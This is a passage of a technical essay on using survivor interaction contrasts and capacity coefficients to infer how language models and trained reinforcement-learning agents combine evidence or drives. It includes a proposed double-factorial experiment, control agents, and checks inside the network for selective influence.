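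The capacity coefficient can sometimes help distinguish a coactive system from a serial AND system. A coactive system that sums its sources should show super capacity, while an ordinary serial AND system should show limited capacity. The coefficient compares survivor or distribution functions at the same moment, so a distorted clock moves its values in time without changing them. However, the comparison also needs trials with one source alone, and the clock must work the same way on those trials. That is doubtful for token counts, since a model may write less just because the prompt is shorter.

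#### Noisy, coarse and inconsistent clocks

Token counts would probably vary even if the true time were fixed. Let k_u(t) be the probability that the count exceeds u when the true time is t. If this probability never falls as t increases, and is the same function in all four conditions, then

SIC_observed(u) = ∫ SIC_true(t) dk_u(t)

The curve measured with a noisy clock is a weighted sum of the true curve's values, with no negative weights. An all-positive or all-negative curve therefore keeps its sign, and the parallel signatures remain. Noise can still make the curves shallower or blur a dip and a rise into each other.

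Measuring response time in coarse steps can hide part of the curve. The coactive system in the table responds after 171 ms in HH, 240 ms in LH and HL, and 400 ms in LL. If each step lasts 250 ms, the HH, LH and HL responses all come in step one and the LL response comes in step two. The dip disappears, leaving only a rise, as in a parallel OR system. This could easily happen with agents that respond within a few steps. Wispinski and colleagues note that their agents' response times were shorter and less variable than those of animals.

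The most serious problem is a clock whose rate changes between conditions. Suppose the parallel AND system in the table writes 20% more tokens for the same work when both sources are weak, perhaps because it expresses more doubt. The LL reading goes up from 500 to 600, which adds a rise after the dip in the SIC and brings the MIC to zero, so the system appears to be serial AND. Wang found that failed attempts at the grid puzzles contained more hedging than successful ones even after controlling for length, so it is realistic to worry that writing style changes with difficulty.

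A model's token count also may not always rise with the work required. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes research on models whose reasoning effort does not match the difficulty of the problems. The researchers trained models to bring their effort on a combined task closer to the sum of their efforts on its parts, which reduced the deviation by 40.5% in a small model. Before using token counts as response times, an experimenter should therefore check that slowing each source alone shifts the whole distribution of counts upward.

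### When there is only a choice

Reasoning models often give wrong answers, and discarding these could remove many of the longest responses, as the grid puzzles show. Gondan extended the interaction contrast to tasks with many errors by analysing correct and wrong responses separately. For each condition, the researcher calculates the probability that a correct response has occurred by time t. This curve levels off at the overall accuracy instead of rising to 1. Under a slightly stronger version of stochastic dominance, the 1995 theorems also apply to these tasks, and the contrasts of these curves provide further predictions to test.

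These contrasts still need a time for every response. A network that answers in one pass provides only the value at which the curve levels off, the probability of a correct answer. The contrast is then a single number:

P_LL − P_LH − P_HL + P_HH

Suppose that both sources support "yes" and that the two channels are independent. Channel A recognizes its source with probability 0.9 at level H and 0.6 at level L, and channel B does so with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. If "yes" requires both channels to recognize their sources, the contrast is 0.30 − 0.48 − 0.45 + 0.72 = +0.09. If either channel is enough, it is 0.80 − 0.92 − 0.95 + 0.98 = −0.09. The sign therefore distinguishes a system that needs both sources from one that needs only one.

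This contrast cannot show whether the channels are serial or parallel, because the order of the checks does not affect the chance that they succeed. Eidels and his co-authors reached the same conclusion about a similar contrast for people.

With a language model, the researcher can read the probability of each answer directly from the network instead of estimating it from repeated trials. But these probabilities depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its next token. At temperature zero, a model that favours "no" even slightly in all four conditions will always answer "no", so the contrast will be zero.

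Pooling is also hard to identify from choices alone. Suppose a system adds the two sources and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Its averages and noise are the same as those of the memoryless agent described earlier. With a threshold of 3, the probabilities of "yes" are 2.3% in LL, 6.7% in LH and HL, and 15.9% in HH, and the contrast is about +0.05. With a threshold of 0, they are 84.1%, 93.3%, 93.3% and 97.7%, and the contrast is about −0.05. The same pooled system can therefore look as if it needs both sources or only one, depending on the threshold.

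## Testing how a trained agent combines two drives

No published study appears to have applied the survivor interaction contrast (SIC) to the drives of a trained agent. Wispinski and colleagues measured response times, but their agents judged a single source of evidence, so they had nothing to combine. Other researchers have trained agents that pursue more than one goal, but recorded only which goal the agents chose. The experiment below is therefore a proposal, and its predictions come from calculation.

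### Where several drives might come from

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published shard theory, an account of how reward shapes human values, on the AI Alignment Forum. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives an example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke.

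The Alignment Forum's page on *shard theory* extends the idea to artificial neural networks. Rewards strengthen the circuits that helped earn them, so those circuits are more likely to activate again in similar situations. An agent could therefore acquire several drives, or shards, each tied to its own contexts. Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans, but this description doesn't specify how the bids combine. The highest bid might win, or they might add up.

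Some evidence suggests that trained agents can have more than one goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time about whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had several goals and that the context affected which one it pursued.

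Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, then offered them pairs of objects, many of them new. They fitted a single score to each object for each agent. In 89.73% of the pairs not used for fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

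Brown and Young also tried to predict the agents' preferences from their training. A model that added up the values of an object's features did better than one that included interactions between features. However, only the additive model accounted for how training on one feature can change the value of another, so the comparison is not a clean test of whether the values add.

### Translating the architectures

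The five standard combinations all have a counterpart for drives that favour the same action.

| How the drives produce the action | Combination |
|---|---|
| The drives race, and the first to complete triggers the action | Parallel OR |
| Both drives run at once, and the action needs both to complete | Parallel AND |
| The agent considers one drive and acts on it | Serial OR |
| The agent considers one drive, then the other, then acts | Serial AND |
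| The drives add to one value, and the agent acts when it reaches a threshold | Coactive |

A recurrent network always works in parallel in the sense that it updates all its units at every step. "Serial" here means that evidence for the second drive has no effect until the agent has finished with the first.

A coactive result would not show how many goals an agent has. Suppose an agent takes red objects and cross-shaped objects, and then meets a red cross. It might have two drives, one towards red things with a strength of 6 and one towards crosses with a strength of 3, which add up to 9. Or it might have the single goal of collecting valuable objects, and value red at 6 and a cross shape at 3. Either way, the total of 9 determines when it acts, so the response times are the same. Brown and Young's scores are ambiguous in the same way, because one number per object can summarize one goal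 or the sum of several.

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built two kinds of agent that had to keep four internal levels, comparable to food and water, close to their targets. One kind had a single network and a single reward that combined all four needs. The other had a separate network and reward for each need, and made its choices by adding up the four networks' values for each action.

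Halfway through training, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the four levels at a value neither kind of agent had encountered. The agents with separate networks kept the other three levels steady, while those with a single network were disrupted and did not clearly recover. A researcher would need a test like this one, disturbing one need and observing the others, to tell a single goal from several summed drives.

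### The experiment

The agent, whose network has a recurrent layer, watches a noisy image of one object and at each step can take it, reject it or wait. It gains a point for taking an object that is red or cross-shaped, loses a point for taking anything else, and loses a little for each wait. The images have to be noisy during training too. When Wispinski and colleagues trained agents on noiseless motion, the agents did no better on average than a single step of evidence would allow.

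The agent must be able to wait because the time it takes to reach an object in a maze is mostly travel time. Brown and Young's agents could only move up, down, left or right, so their step counts depended heavily on distance and walls.

In training, an object can be red or a cross, but never both. An agent that needed both features would never take anything, so training rules out an AND rule. It doesn't determine whether the two drives race, add up or take turns when both features are present. (To study AND rules, the experimenter could train other agents for which only red crosses earn a point.)

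The experimenter should mix the two kinds of object from the start of training. When Brown and Young trained agents on two goals in succession and the goals shared a feature, the agents placed much less value on the second goal's new feature. Their agents also tended to generalize more by shape than by colour. The experimenter should therefore test each feature alone, and adjust the saturation of the red and the sharpness of the cross until each has a strong (H) and a weak (L) level that produce clearly different response times.

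After training, the experimenter freezes the network's weights and runs the nine kinds of trial from the double factorial design, with each feature absent, weak or strong. Every run gets fresh noise. The experimenter should repeat this with agents that started from different random weights and analyse each agent separately, because the same training could produce different architectures.

Some runs may reach the time limit without a response. *Spiking Neural Models for Decision-Making Tasks with Learning* (2025) treats such runs as having no decision. In the SIC, these runs count as not having responded by the limit, so the curve is valid up to that point. The mean interaction contrast (MIC) is not valid because it needs the missing response times. This problem may rarely matter, since Wispinski and colleagues' agents failed to respond on only 0.35% of trials.

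The analysis then follows the same order as with people:

1. Check that each feature alone shifts the whole distribution of response times, and that the four survivor functions are in the expected order.
2. Calculate the SIC and the MIC and test them for significance.
3. Calculate the capacity coefficient, C(t), to see whether two features together are faster or slower than a race predicts.

A simulated agent can also settle cases that remain ambiguous in human data, because researchers can keep collecting trials. Zhang and colleagues could not decide whether one participant in their trackball experiments was a serial AND or a coactive processor, because the participant's MIC was positive but not significant.

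### A race and a sum with identical response times

Some pairs of systems remain indistinguishable even with unlimited trials. Suppose drive A completes at a rate of 0.20 per step when its feature is strong and 0.05 when it is weak, and drive B at 0.10 and 0.04. The probability that a drive with rate r is still incomplete after t steps is e^(−rt), so a rate of 0.20 means about an 18% chance of completing at each step.

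If the drives race independently, the agent has not yet acted only if both are incomplete. The probabilities multiply, which means that the rates add: 0.30 in HH, 0.24 in HL, 0.15 in LH and 0.09 in LL. After ten steps,

SIC(10) = e^(−0.9) − e^(−1.5) − e^(−2.4) + e^(−3.0) ≈ 0.14

If the agent instead has only one process, whose rate is the sum of a contribution from each feature, its rates are also 0.30, 0.24, 0.15 and 0.09. It therefore has exactly the same distribution of response times as before in each condition. Capacity cannot distinguish the two systems either, because C is 1 at every step in both. This is the case from the 1995 theory in which a coactive system needs only one count to respond.

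The two systems can be told apart if the pooled process must produce two events before the agent acts. The survivor function is then e^(−λt)(1 + λt), where λ is the summed rate. The table compares several systems with the same rates.

| System | SIC at step 3 | SIC at step 10 | SIC at step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race (parallel OR) | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| Summed drives, one event | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.01 |
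| Summed drives, two events | −0.02 | +0.11 | +0.06 |
| Both drives must complete (parallel AND) | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| One drive, then the other (serial AND) | −0.03 | −0.12 | +0.04 |

The two-event system has the coactive signature, but the dip is tiny. It reaches its lowest point, about −0.02, near step 3 and ends before step 6. The experimenter needs roughly 15,000 runs in each condition, or 60,000 in total, for a dip of that size to be significant at the 5% level under the 2010 test. Each person in the 2004 memory experiment did only about 5,600 trials, but 60,000 runs are feasible for an agent. Brown and Young ran 27,600 episodes with each of theirs.

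Sampling error would still hide the dip about half the time with 15,000 runs per condition. Detecting it 95% of the time would take about 31,000 runs per condition.

Measuring capacity would reveal the difference with far fewer runs. When both features are strong, the two-event system has not acted by step 10 on 20% of runs, whereas the runs with one feature predict 30% for a race. A few hundred runs per condition would normally be enough to detect this gap. But separate drives that speed each other up could also produce it, so the experimenter still needs the SIC and some evidence from inside the network.

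The length of a step matters too. Wispinski and colleagues trained some agents at 60 steps per simulated second, and others at 180 to see the internal dynamics in more detail. If an agent took a third as many steps over the same period, the dip would last fewer than two steps.

The dip may be easier to find in many real agents. A common design scores each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so adding a fixed amount to an action's score multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. When the chance of acting at each step is small, drives that add to the score therefore roughly multiply the rate of acting.

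Suppose the rate is 0.02 when both features are weak, a strong A feature triples it, and a strong B feature doubles it. The four rates are then 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.12, and the SIC falls to about −0.11 near step 7 before it rises. About 500 runs per condition would make that dip significant, even though a single event is enough to trigger the action. The race and the sum are indistinguishable only when the drives add to the rate itself.

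Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, describe a simulation of responses to sights and sounds in which adding the two signals gave the largest possible gain in speed. An agent that loses points by waiting might therefore learn to add its two drives.

### Control agents

Before trusting a diagnosis of the trained agent, the experimenter should run the same analysis on agents whose architecture is known. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues for testing neuroscience's standard methods of analysis on artificial networks, because there is little evidence that these methods find what they are meant to find, and researchers can observe and manipulate every part of an artificial network.

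A race control could have two separate networks, one that sees only colour and one that sees only shape, with the agent acting as soon as either network reaches a decision. The same networks make a parallel AND control if the agent waits for both, and a serial control if the second network receives no input until the first has finished. Dulberg and colleagues' two designs, with a wait action added, would give two coactive controls, one with several drives and one with a single reward. If the analysis can't identify how these agents combine their processes from a given number of runs, it is unlikely to do so for the trained agent from the same number.

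Some published designs fall outside the five combinations and would make useful harder cases. In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (2021), separate decision mechanisms submit bids and the agent selects one of them. This differs slightly from a race. Suppose that at each step the agent acts at the higher of the two drives' rates. With the rates above, that is 0.20 in both HH and HL, 0.10 in LH and 0.05 in LL. The SIC is never negative and reaches about +0.24 at step 10, so the agent looks like a parallel OR system. It differs only in capacity, since with both features strong, C is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.10), or 0.67, instead of 1.

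Shards that are active only in certain contexts could cause a similar mistake. An agent might follow just one drive on each run. If its chance of following each drive is the same in all four conditions, the SIC is flat, as for serial OR. If it always follows the drive with the stronger feature, and picks at random when the features are equally strong, the SIC is positive throughout and about +0.39 at step 10. In this second case, the agent again looks like a parallel OR system with limited capacity, although the drives never race.

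*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent with four controllers, for stabilizing, avoiding, approaching and exploring. Each proposes a movement, and the agent takes a weighted average of the proposals. The weights come from a softmax function and add up to 1, so giving one controller more weight takes weight away from the others. If two controllers both have priority 1, each has a weight of 0.50, and raising one's priority to 2 cuts the other's weight to 0.27. This weighting scheme violates selective influence by design, so experimenters could use such an agent to test whether their checks detect a violation.

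### Checking selective influence inside the network

Researchers can record every unit in a trained agent at every step. Wispinski and colleagues trained a simple decoder to predict "left" or "right" from the recurrent layer's activity throughout each trial. In the proposed experiment, one decoder could track the evidence for red and another the evidence for a cross. Under selective influence, the red signal should develop the same way whether the cross is weak or strong. If both signals have a clear completion time, the experimenter also has the pairs of durations needed for the linear feasibility test.

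A decoder can pick up information that the agent never uses, so the experimenter also has to intervene. Mini and colleagues found eleven feature maps (grids of activity inside their network) that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these maps with activity recorded in another maze. In 40% of 200 mazes, activity from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the network's most likely move where the routes diverged. Activity from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed that move in 11%, so the maps also carried some other information.

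The experimenter could also replace the activity that tracks red with activity from a run where the red is equally strong but the cross differs in strength. The distribution of response times should not change.

Networks can also represent the same thing in several places. Editing all eleven maps steered the maze network less effectively than moving the cheese, which suggests that other parts of the network also represented the cheese's location. An experimenter who found one clean signal for red could therefore miss a second one that the cross affects.

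Disturbing one unit at a time is a poor way to find such duplicates, because the other copy keeps working. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) tested this in networks whose redundant parts were known. A method based on single units scored 0.01 and one that disturbed pairs scored 0.54, on a scale where 1 means ranking every redundant pair ahead of all the others.

The single-unit method was also worse at predicting the effects of pairs chosen because they interact, even though simple addition worked well for most pairs. Brown and Young's additive model could similarly be accurate overall but miss strong interactions between a few features.

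If selective influence fails, shared representations are the most likely reason. Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017), in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, trained 480 networks on sets of 4 to 30 tasks. They treated two tasks as dependent if their average activity patterns correlated above 0.8 in the hidden or output layer, or if a third task linked them. The size of the largest set of independent tasks almost perfectly matched the number of tasks a network could do at once with 90% accuracy.

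An experimenter could compare the activity on red-only and cross-only runs in the same way. A high correlation could mean that the two drives interfere. But 0.8 may not be the right threshold for this agent, because it produces one action, whereas Petri and colleagues' networks gave separate answers to several tasks.

Even slight interference matters when the experimenter is looking for a dip of 0.02. Suppose the drives race, but two strong features help each other a little and raise the HH rate from 0.30 to 0.34. The SIC then dips to about −0.02 at step 1, as deep as the dip from the two-event pooled process. An experiment with enough runs to detect pooling would also detect the dip caused by this interference.

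This dip is over by about step 3, when the pooled system's dip is deepest. C is constant at 1.13 here, whereas in the pooled system it is about 1.5 at step 3 and 1.3 at step 10. These differences could identify the cause if the rest of the model is right.

An experimenter can also change the drives directly instead of changing the image. Mini and colleagues weakened the agent's pursuit of cheese by subtracting one pattern of activity, and strengthened its tendency to go to the corner by adding another. Making both edits at once produced both effects, and they were surprised that the edits did not interfere with each other.

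This is encouraging, but they measured which moves the network chose, not how long it took to commit. Subtracting the cheese pattern also usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may remove a source of information entirely, whereas calculating the SIC requires only weakening it.

### Drives that favour different actions

The SIC applies only when both drives favour the same action. Suppose a red object is on the left and a cross is on the right, and the agent can take only one. In a race with rates of 0.20 for red and 0.10 for the cross, the agent goes left on two-thirds of runs and takes 3.3 steps on average. Weakening the cross so that its rate drops to 0.04 raises the average to 4.2 steps, because the cross now wins fewer quick races.

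In a pooled system, the two drives would push a single total in opposite directions. Suppose red adds 0.20 per step, the cross subtracts 0.10, and the agent goes left when the total reaches 1. The decision then takes 10 steps. With a weaker cross that subtracts only 0.04, it takes 6.25. Weakening the opposing drive speeds up a pooled decision, whereas it slows a race.

The conflict contrast function uses the same kind of comparison, but its predictions need recalculating for drives because a competing drive can trigger a response by itself, unlike the conflicting source in the Stroop task. With the rates above, the racing agent's function would be negative, a result that would have ruled out parallel OR in the Stroop task. The pooled agent's function would still be positive.

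The agent's choices alone would not show whether its drives race each other or whether it works out a total value for each object and compares the two. In this kind of race, the probability of going left is the red rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Brown and Young's scores predict choices with the same formula if each score is the logarithm of a rate, so we would expect their agents' choices under either explanation. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to weaken the less attractive object and see whether the agent takes longer to commit.
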